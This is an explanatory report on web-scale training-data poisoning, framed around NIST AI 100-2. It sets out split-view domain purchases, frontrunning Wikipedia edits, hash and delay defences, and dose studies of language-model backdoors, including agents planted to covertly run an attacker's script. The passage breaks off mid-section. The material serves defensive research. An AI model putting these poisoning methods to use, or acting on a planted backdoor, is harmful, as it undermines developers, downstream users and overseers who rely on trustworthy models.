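# Securing web-scale training data against poisoning: the scale challenge in NIST AI 100-2

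## What NIST means by the scale challenge

Developers train large AI models on more text and images from the public web than people can check by hand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. A token is a word or part of one. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading day and night would need about 60,000 years to read it all. Much of that text is on pages that strangers can edit, or on domains that strangers can buy if the owner lets them lapse. Someone who puts material crafted for the purpose there before a developer collects it may be able to control part of the finished model's behavior.

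"The scale challenge" is a heading in the closing section of AI 100-2, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that sorts the known attacks on machine learning into a taxonomy and gives them standard names. The report has two final editions. The first, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), has 2023 in its number but came out in January 2024, and the second followed in March 2025. Both draw on a literature review, conversations with experts and the authors' own research, so they are closer to surveys of the field than to reports of tests. NIST describes its guidance as voluntary and states that the document has no force of law.

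On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, 2026), which builds on the AI 100-2 series. Data poisoning is still among the keywords, but NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Comments close on 18 December 2026. For now the March 2025 text is the latest final edition. Its status page lists only small changes, a corrected file in April 2025 and a note in June about an error in the front matter.

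### The terms

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others adapt to many uses. A customer-service chatbot and a coding assistant may run on the same foundation model. A fault planted in it can therefore turn up in products whose makers never saw the training data.

Training happens in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of raw, low-quality internet text. Post-training then makes the model a useful and safe assistant, using much smaller sets of carefully written answers and human judgments. The scale challenge is mostly about pre-training, but attackers can reach post-training too. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may collect instructions and ratings from large numbers of people, some of whom could be hostile.

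Data poisoning means inserting or changing training examples so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The attacker needs to control only part of the data. One possible result is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a phrase or pattern the attacker has chosen. NIST's examples include a word that makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request and a coding assistant that suggests insecure code. A backdoor is hard to test for because the model behaves normally without the trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never type it. The 2025 edition cites research in which planted behaviour survived safety training, so a developer cannot rely on post-training to remove it.

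The last distinction is between two ways of distributing large datasets. Some publishers release only a list of web addresses with labels or captions, and each user downloads the content separately. For example, the link-list dataset LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, gives addresses and captions for more than five billion images, but the images stay on the servers that already hosted them. Other publishers release a snapshot, a stored copy of web content from a certain time. The Wikimedia Foundation regularly releases snapshots of Wikipedia, and the non-profit Common Crawl releases snapshots of billions of pages from across the web.

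### The argument and its weak premise

NIST discusses the scale challenge briefly in section 4.2.1 of the 2025 edition. Developers have been investing in larger models and datasets, and models that handle pictures or sound as well as text need large amounts of each. Few developers publish key details about their sources, and in most cases no single entity controls all the data used to train a given model. NIST describes data repositories as "a list of labels and data links to other servers", which hold the actual samples. It concludes that this arrangement "challenges the classic definition of the corporate cybersecurity perimeter" and creates risks that are difficult to mitigate.

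The perimeter is the traditional model of network security, in which a company's staff, machines and files are inside a boundary, the public is outside, and the security team monitors the points of entry. Suppose a company trains an image model from a list of links, and some of the links point to a hobby photographer's domain. The photographer stops paying for the domain, and a stranger buys it and puts different pictures at the same addresses. The company's training job then downloads those pictures, as designed. The firewall and access logs record an ordinary download because nobody broke into the company's network. The tampering happened on a machine the company never had the right to inspect.

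The growth in data is well documented, although NIST AI 100-2 mentions elsewhere that performance also depends on data quality. A developer might therefore be able to gain some safety by training on less data from better sources. The passage on scale does not discuss this option.

The premise about secrecy differs from the rest because it concerns whether outsiders can check for poisoning. When a developer keeps its sources to itself, a researcher who finds a poisoned page cannot tell which models were trained on it, and neither can a business that has built a product on one of them. Secrecy does not itself let attackers in. If anything, it makes them guess which sites matter, though Wikipedia is an easy guess. In the 2023 edition, NIST named two language models as exceptions to this secrecy, BLOOM, from the open BigScience project, and Meta's LLaMA.

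The premise about links is the weakest, at least as NIST words it. It describes LAION-5B very well and is roughly true of image-text datasets generally, but it is mostly false of the text corpora behind language models. Common Crawl and the Wikipedia dumps are copies stored by the publisher, so everyone who downloads a given release should receive the same files. LLaMA, one of NIST's examples of openness, got most of its training text from Common Crawl. NIST is more careful in section 3.2.1, on data poisoning attacks, where it writes only that dataset publishers "may provide a list of URLs".

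The conclusion probably holds even without the premise, because the claim about control is enough to support it. Outsiders wrote the pages and could edit them up to the moment of capture, regardless of who stores the copy. Storage does affect when an attacker can act. With a link list, the attacker can swap the content years after publication, whereas with a snapshot the poison has to be in place when the crawler or the dump captures the page. These are separate attacks that need separate defences, which is easy to miss if one takes NIST's sentence at face value.

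NIST cites one paper for its claim that the perimeter no longer encloses the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that attacks of both kinds were feasible and cheap. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote that paper and both editions of AI 100-2. This is not improper, since agencies recruit people who know the subject, but it means the NIST report is not independent confirmation of the paper's findings.

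### What changed between the editions

NIST published the two editions fourteen months apart, and the passage on scale changed more than its heading suggests. Most of the rewording makes the claims more modest. In the 2023 edition, NIST wrote that training data grow "proportionally" with models, whereas in 2025 it refers to recent trends. The 2023 edition also said that no single organization, "even nation", contains the full data for a given language model. Read literally, that is wrong, since a developer must have the whole training set to train on it. The 2025 wording is about who controls the data, which is the claim the argument depends on.

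NIST also changed its description of the security perimeter, from "obsolete" in 2023 to merely challenged in 2025. The later description fits better because a company's defences, although they don't protect the data before it reaches the company's own disks, still protect the stored dataset, the training code and the finished model.

In 2025 NIST also narrowed the scale challenge to a security problem, in which outsiders can tamper with data that nobody can fully inspect. In 2023 the same heading had also covered synthetic text, which people can now generate in huge quantities, often without a watermark (a hidden signal that identifies it as machine-made). Later models that train on this text may get worse, an effect known as model collapse. The 2025 passage mentions none of this. Watermarking appears elsewhere in the 2025 edition, in a discussion of defences against malicious prompts, where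 NIST notes that no technique is effective and robust under all circumstances. NIST doesn't explain the cut, but a plausible reason is that the report is about attacks and model collapse needs no attacker.

Both editions warn about a data poisoning tool made for artists. NIST writes of "tools" and names none in the passage, but it cites only one article, by Melissa Heikkilä in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2023, which is about Nightshade. Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago developed this tool to help artists fight back against generative AI. An artist runs a picture through Nightshade before posting it online. Nightshade makes changes to the pixels that people hardly notice but that teach a model a wrong association, for instance between the word "dog" and the look of a cat. If a company scrapes enough such pictures without permission, its model starts to produce dogs that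 look like cats.

Artists can use the tool to protect their copyright, as NIST acknowledges, but NIST worries that it works equally well for attackers who want to sabotage a model. That concern seems right, because the tool lowers the skill an attacker needs and a dataset as large as LAION-5B offers many places to put poisoned images. However, the warning covers only image data, and NIST offers no evidence that anyone has used the tool maliciously.

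### What NIST recommends

The largest addition in 2025 is a paragraph on mitigations. Its content is not new. In the 2023 edition nearly all of it stood under another heading, on the theoretical limits of robustness, and NIST moved it to where a reader worried about web data would look. It covers three families of defence:

- Sanitization, which means cleaning suspect examples out of the data before training or repairing the model afterwards.
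- Attestation, a signed statement, checkable by others, about the origin or integrity of data. The National Security Commission on AI, a US government advisory body, recommended this in its final report in 2021.
- Certified defences, training methods with a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker poisons at most a stated number of examples.

NIST's recommendation became weaker in the move. In 2023 NIST wrote that sanitization "should be widely used" and that developers should combine it with attestation. In 2025 it wrote that sanitization reduces the impact of a range of attacks and that developers "can" combine the two. It also added the caveat that "it is unclear how effective mitigations will prove to be" as attacks become more sophisticated.

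NIST's wording on certified defences hardly changed between the January 2024 and March 2025 editions. In both, NIST calls the results encouraging and asks for research on more general assumptions about the data, on inputs unlike the training data, on more complex models and several kinds of data at once, and on better performance. It also lists very large models, the ones that train on web-scale data, as a further challenge. A survey can lag behind its field, but a breakthrough between the two editions would probably have changed the wording.

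Earlier in the 2025 edition, section 3.2.3 gives more practical advice on mitigating supply chain attacks. Some of it is for organizations that may already have a poisoned model. They can look inside the model for features that correspond to a backdoor, or try to detect triggers in users' inputs as they arrive. They can also treat the model as an untrusted component and design the surrounding software to limit the damage from a bad output. None of this depends on knowing where the data came from, which helps businesses that use somebody else's model.

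NIST makes two suggestions for protecting the data themselves. The first is a basic integrity check on web downloads. The dataset's publisher releases a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and whoever downloads the file checks that its hash matches. This would have detected files changed by the stranger who bought the photographer's domain, provided that the publisher computed the hashes before the sale. The second suggestion is to filter out poisoned samples, though NIST acknowledges that finding them in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". The hash check is much easier because a computer can do it without judging what the file contains. For the same reason, it can't detect poison that was already on the page when the publisher computed the hash.

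## Is it the same data? Split-view and frontrunning poisoning

Integrity, in the narrow sense, means that the data a developer trains on are the data that were collected. A dataset full of false statements still has integrity if every user receives them unchanged. Other checks are of little use without integrity, because the developer may download a different image from the one the publisher carefully inspected and labeled.

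Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set and studied the resulting damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could gain that ability. It described one attack on link lists and another on snapshots. The revised version, for a 2024 security conference, used domain prices from July 2023.

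### Split-view poisoning

Publishers of image datasets may release only links because five billion pictures take up several hundred terabytes and many raise copyright or privacy problems. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content behind a link after the publisher has compiled the list, so later users see something different from what the publisher saw.

The simplest way to do this is to buy a lapsed domain, as the stranger did with the hobby photographer's. The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses to the list. But the list is public, so the attacker can look for lapsed domains whose pictures have useful captions before buying one. The attacker doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, since every download after the purchase will include the poison.

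To find out how much of a dataset was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten popular image datasets, from two data centers, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also had it on offer. They left out domains held by squatters, who buy up lapsed names to resell them, because those are slow and expensive to get. Then they ranked the rest by images per dollar. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought at least 0.01% of the images in the least exposed dataset and at least 0.61% in the most exposed. Three of the ten show the range:

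| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

The authors estimate that 0.01% of any of the datasets would have cost under $60 a year, and earlier experiments had found that share sufficient for some attacks. In LAION-400M, it is about 41,000 images. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but even a tiny share of a huge dataset contains many images. The $1,000 would have bought about 600 images in FaceScrub and more than 200,000 in either of the LAION datasets.

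A dataset can be vulnerable on the day it comes out. COYO-700M, a list of 747 million image links, appeared on 30 August 2022. Researchers checked it that day and found that $1,000 would already have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.1% of the links. Collecting the links had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains collected first had lapsed before the release.

These attacks would matter little if everyone who wanted the datasets already had a copy. To see whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests. They received about 15 million a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. They therefore counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset, including some from all six domains,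 and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 3.3 million images, these criteria reduced 2,401 IP addresses to 64.

Even with this strict test, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, since the test would have missed anyone who spread a download over several machines. But not every download leads to a trained model, and nobody can tell from the logs how many downloaders were students and how many were companies building products.

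The researchers did not poison any data. Their server responded to every image request with a "not found" error, which download tools skip, and on its home page they offered to return the domain to anyone who had lost it by accident.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They had the original files for CC3M, and among its domains with more than ten images they found one suspicious case. It belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. For LAION-400M they had only embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what each picture shows. By August 2022, 183 million images no longer closely matched their embeddings. They examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.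 This is good evidence that nobody had attacked CC3M on any significant scale, but rather weak evidence about LAION-400M. They did not check the other eight datasets.

### Hash checks and what they cost

The hash check that NIST recommends would stop this attack, provided the download tool discards every picture that fails it. An attacker would need a poisoned picture with the same hash as the original, and nobody knows how to make one for a modern hash function such as SHA-256. Carlini and colleagues call the protection perfect. That seems right as long as the publisher computed the hash before the attacker got control of the domain, and nobody has tampered with the list.

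But most images change for innocent reasons. Websites resize, crop and re-encode them, and each of these changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, about 62% of those still online, and leave the user with a third of the original dataset. The search for past attacks suggests that nearly all of the discarded images would be harmless.

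Perceptual hashes are a compromise that can catch accidents, such as a squatter's advertisement in place of a photograph, but cannot stop an attacker. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how a picture looks, so a resized copy gets the same value or a very similar one. A check that tolerates resizing must accept many different files for each value. Researchers have shown that an attacker can exploit this by making small changes to a picture's pixels until its hash matches a chosen value. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, so an attacker can find the value to match in the published list.

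Publishers could also periodically download their own data again and remove or review anything that has changed, as the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies advise in *AI Data Security* (2025). They could then issue new hashes for images that had only been resized. But someone, or a program, would have to decide which changes were harmless, and even a small dataset like CC3M has 1.8 million changes.

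Adoption has been patchy. After the authors contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, the larger CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The authors also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. However, the check is optional, and optional checks have a poor record. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released in 2023 after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

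The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new flaw. The authors replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. They added that LAION-400M's publishers had made the hashes optional because many people "prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". The reviewers had a point about novelty, since file hashes are an old idea. But the paper's main finding was about what publishers and users actually do, and the authors' reply on that point is hard to dispute.

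LAION also used its hashes to remove links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B contained them. LAION (2024) compared the hashes with lists from child-protection organizations and removed 2,236 links without having to open any of them. The hashes can't reveal pictures that were swapped before LAION computed them. It did so in March 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues, but the underlying web crawls ran only up to September 2022. If someone swapped a picture in between, LAION would have recorded the hash of the replacement.

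The cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, gives a hash for each image as well as its address, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. LAION's page for the English part on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, has shown 1,781 downloads in one month.

Judging by a few recent releases, image hashes do not seem to have become standard. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of how website owners can refuse to have their images used, describes the usual dataset as pairs of URLs and texts, without the images. The release plan for *DEJIMA* (2025), a large Japanese image-text dataset, includes links, captions, scores and lists of detected objects but doesn't mention hashes. The October 2026 release behind *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) is more careful and has a SHA-256 hash for every record. However, that hash covers the caption, not the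 image, which each record identifies by its location in a packaged image file.

### Frontrunning poisoning

Split-view poisoning doesn't work on a snapshot, because everyone downloads the same stored copy. However, an attacker can still poison the page before the publisher copies it. Wikipedia editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone by the next snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits the page just before the snapshot program reaches it. Even if editors revert the change soon afterwards, it stays in the stored copy. A hash check would pass because the data used are still the data collected, but developers would get a version of the page that Wikipedia's editors rejected.

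The attack depends on knowing when the program will reach a given page. In 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, and the whole run took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the start time, and the pace hardly changed between runs, so if one run reached an article after seven hours, the next would reach it after about seven hours.

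Wikimedia did not publish the time at which it copied each article, but Carlini and colleagues could estimate it from the edit histories. If the stored copy of an article includes an edit from 9:10 but not one from 9:50, Wikimedia must have copied the article between those times. Applying the same reasoning to neighboring articles narrows the range. From these results, they estimated that an attacker could predict an article's copy time to within an hour on average.

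An hour's uncertainty leaves the attacker with a trade-off, because an edit made too late misses the snapshot and one made too early gives editors time to revert it. In 18 months of edit histories, the authors found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They then calculated the share of malicious edits that would end up in the snapshot for each possible lead time. To be conservative, they counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest time the program might have copied the page and survived until the latest such time. At the best lead time, 6.5% of edits succeeded.

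The 6.5% figure means that about one edit in fifteen would get into the snapshot if the attacker tried once on each article. Poisoning 6.5% of English Wikipedia would require millions of edits within about a day, and the authors say that edit limits and bans would probably keep an attacker well below that. *AI Data Security* nevertheless says that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", which presents a cautious estimate as a demonstrated result. An attacker who targets only a few articles may have better odds than one in fifteen, because they can restore the edit after each reversion. The authors did not test any of this on the live site because that would have meant vandalizing it.

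They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of them the attack was easier than in English, mainly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and are copied on a more regular schedule. This matters because datasets in other languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia. In English, Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection of text from many sources.

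### Shuffling or delaying the snapshot

One defence is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a given page will be copied. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia. If copying all the articles takes 24 hours and a malicious edit survives for 2.5 hours, the chance of copying the page in that time is 2.5/24, or about 10%. Random order would protect about 90% of the articles.

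The remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% estimated for Wikipedia without any defence because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% is a lower bound for an attacker with imprecise timing. An attacker who knew the exact minute an article would be copied would succeed much more often. Random ordering prevents attackers from knowing that minute, but it doesn't help against someone who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts. The 2.5 hours is also an average, so edits to an obscure article may survive much longer.

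The more thorough defence is to make the copy, hold it, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The editors have to be trusted because attackers could otherwise use the delay to delete good material. On English Wikipedia, editors make about 50% of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so holding the copy for a day would cut the vandalism that gets through from 50% to 10%. A day's delay matters little for a snapshot that comes out once or twice a month. But neither defence helps if editors never notice the edit, for instance because it looks reasonable to a person and affects only how a model learns.

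At least one dataset has used a delay in practice. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), an image dataset drawn partly from Wikimedia's collections, delayed adding newer files so that Wikimedia's volunteers had time to vet them.

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since rebuilt much of its dump system, though apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 Wikimedia (2026) dropped the mid-month snapshot and began publishing a new set of exports, which it recommends as more stable. An engineering note, Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025), describes the source for exports of current pages as a table of every page's latest text, updated daily. The old article-by-article timetable should therefore no longer apply to these files. They may be no safer, though, because if the export captures all pages as they stood at one known time,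 an attacker has only one time to predict.

Wikimedia's notes on the change mention neither random order nor a delay for review. The old system still produces the file that contains just the articles and a few related kinds of page, and Wikimedia said it had no plans to stop. Anyone who trains on that file is presumably as exposed as before, though the exposure now comes once a month. Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records that the new exports come with SHA-256 hashes. These let users confirm that a file arrived intact, but a file exported with a poisoned article in it would also pass.

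### Common Crawl

Neither kind of defence works for Common Crawl. Its publisher stores the pages, so a hash can show only that a user's copy matches the publisher's. Detecting whether someone tampered with a page before the crawl would require a trusted earlier version, and there isn't one. The previous crawl is no substitute because legitimate pages, such as a news site's front page, can change completely between visits.

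Delaying the release wouldn't help much either, since the web as a whole has no editors who review changes and undo the bad ones. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain at any time before the next crawl and leave malicious content there.

*AI Data Security* suggests accepting material only when many websites agree on it. It also advises organizations not to use web-crawled data that they cannot vet themselves until there is some infrastructure for establishing trust. For a language model developer, that could mean giving up Common Crawl, the source of most of LLaMA's training text.

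## How much poison is enough, and how much gets through

Researchers measure the amount of poison either as a share of the training data or as a number of documents. Whether a larger dataset is safer depends on which of these determines if an attack succeeds. If an attack needs 0.1% of the training tokens, the attacker must supply 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion, and 11 billion to poison one trained on 11 trillion. Few attackers could plant that much. But if the attack needs 250 documents regardless of dataset size, the extra clean data gives no protection, and a larger dataset may even help the attacker because it includes more pages that strangers can edit.

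### From shares to numbers

Early experiments usually reported the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced pictures that an attacker could have controlled by buying $1,000 worth of domains. They chose pictures whose captions already contained the label they wanted. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model mislabel a target image in 60% of cases. Replacing the same number made a safety filter flag a target image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

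In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of a language model's pre-training data. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, so the attacker controlled 100 million tokens. They tried to plant four behaviors. Three depended on a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating a confidential prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, preferring one product or false fact over another, needed no trigger. All except compliance with harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack worked even when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the data.

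Zhang and colleagues argued that 0.1% was realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they drew on and an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the corpus. Like *AI Data Security*, they mistook the success rate of a well-timed edit for the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the poisoned share of the training data was the right measure. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

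The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers scored the attack using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text, and the poisoned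 models finished with rises above 200.

The pattern held in two further tests. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples. In the second, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

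One probable reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which offsets the extra clean text. Another may be that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, at least in fine-tuning. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Their explanation is that the model can't tell from the poisoned examples alone whether the German goes with the task or with the name. The clean examples show the same task without the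 name, so the model ties the German to "Michael". The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

Dilution does work against an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models with and without corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed

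Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Standard smooth models of learning predict an exponent of 2, because the poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε, and near an optimum the loss grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which the authors attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful signal. Either way, the damage depends on the share, so adding clean data reduces it.

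### Harder behaviors and later training

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior to plant, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviors need more documents. They also did not put their pre-trained models through realistic post-training. When they continued training the models backdoored to switch to German on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

A harder behavior seems to need more poison. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model to test a backdoor that makes an agent covertly call a software tool. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the threshold was higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. Even when 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, they did not reliably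 install the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test of pre-training poison so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned web text, then turned them into command-line agents with clean post-training, including reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The planted behavior was to download and run a script from the attacker's web address. They tested two triggers, a rare string of punctuation and any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything.

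At a dose of 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, the path trigger made the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issue the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. Larger models were more vulnerable, with the same measure at 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. For a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter agent's rate was 50.9%. The poison worked much better as ordinary prose that stated the rule, such as a note about a software update, than as sample conversations that demonstrated it.

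Small doses did far less. The table gives the success rate after all post-training for the rare-string trigger, again over 32 attempts, with one training run per cell:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15B tokens | 1.7B model, 40B tokens | 4B model, 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | not tested | not tested | 20.0% |

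With the path trigger, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes. These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. The runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison by volume, and they had little effect. The figure of 250 therefore does not hold for making an agent run malicious commands after full post-training, at least at these sizes.

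The 50,000-document row is also some evidence against the view that only the number of poisoned documents matters. If that view were right, the 4-billion-parameter model should have been at least as easy to poison as the 1.7-billion one, but the attack almost disappeared in the 4-billion model, which had two and a half times as much training text. However, single runs are weak evidence here, since three otherwise identical runs of the largest model at the 0.1% dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

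How much of a backdoor later training removes seems to depend on how the attacker planted it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) starts from models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters in which a planted backdoor worked every time. Clean fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not consistently lower it further. A version designed to persist still worked 21% to 74% of the time after fine-tuning. This attacker tampered with the model itself, which gives more control than posting text on the web, but the results suggest that developers can't count on ordinary post-training to remove a backdoor completely.

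### How much text reaches training

All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training set. A real attacker has to get it through data curation, the automatic extraction, deduplication and quality filtering that turns crawled pages into training data. The inclusion probability is the chance that planted text ends up in the final training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated it for comments posted under web pages.

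They split the estimate into three steps. First, they searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4%. Next, they replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with planted questions and answers, and ran the software that extracts plain text. The planted text remained in 71.9% of cases. Finally, they applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Of the pages that reached each filter, 28.8% passed the rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% passed the check for English and 47.1% passed the quality classifier, which leaves 5.5%. Together:

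0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages, which an automated program could feasibly do. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

Other factors make the attack harder. The 3.4% counts pages that have comments, but in a separate count by Graf and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted posts without an account. The researchers tested posting only on private copies of websites, to avoid harming real ones, so the estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators who delete a comment before the crawler arrives. It also relies on one curation pipeline. Most of the poisoned pages that the pipeline's filters removed would have been rejected anyway, since pages with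 their original comments survived 7.2% of the time.

Poisoning through advertisements doesn't work, even though anyone can pay to place them on thousands of sites. Common Crawl stores a page's code without running it, and advertisements load only when a browser runs that code. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most advertisements were in separate frames that text extraction cannot read, and the little text outside those frames came from the advertising platforms' software, not from advertisers.

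The researchers also trained models on comment-style poison that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer that favored the attacker's choice. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a 0.1% dose of poison raised this rate from 52.5% to 71.5%, a shift of 19 points. After clean instruction training, the gap between the poisoned and unpoisoned models was only 2.6 points, which could be noise because there were 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

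In these experiments, larger models generally kept less of the poison after post-training, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more. The kind of poison may explain the difference. Clean post-training changes ordinary answers, where a brand preference shows up, but it never includes the trigger that activates a backdoor. However, Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the question is open.

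A dose of 0.1% is also far more than an attacker could deliver through comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so its dose was 52 million tokens, or roughly a million comments. At the estimated inclusion probability, the attacker would have to try commenting on nearly 800 million pages.

### Can 250 comments do the work of 250 documents?

Graf and colleagues divide the threshold of 250 from Souly and colleagues by their own inclusion probability. This step is weaker than it looks, because the two papers are about different kinds of text.

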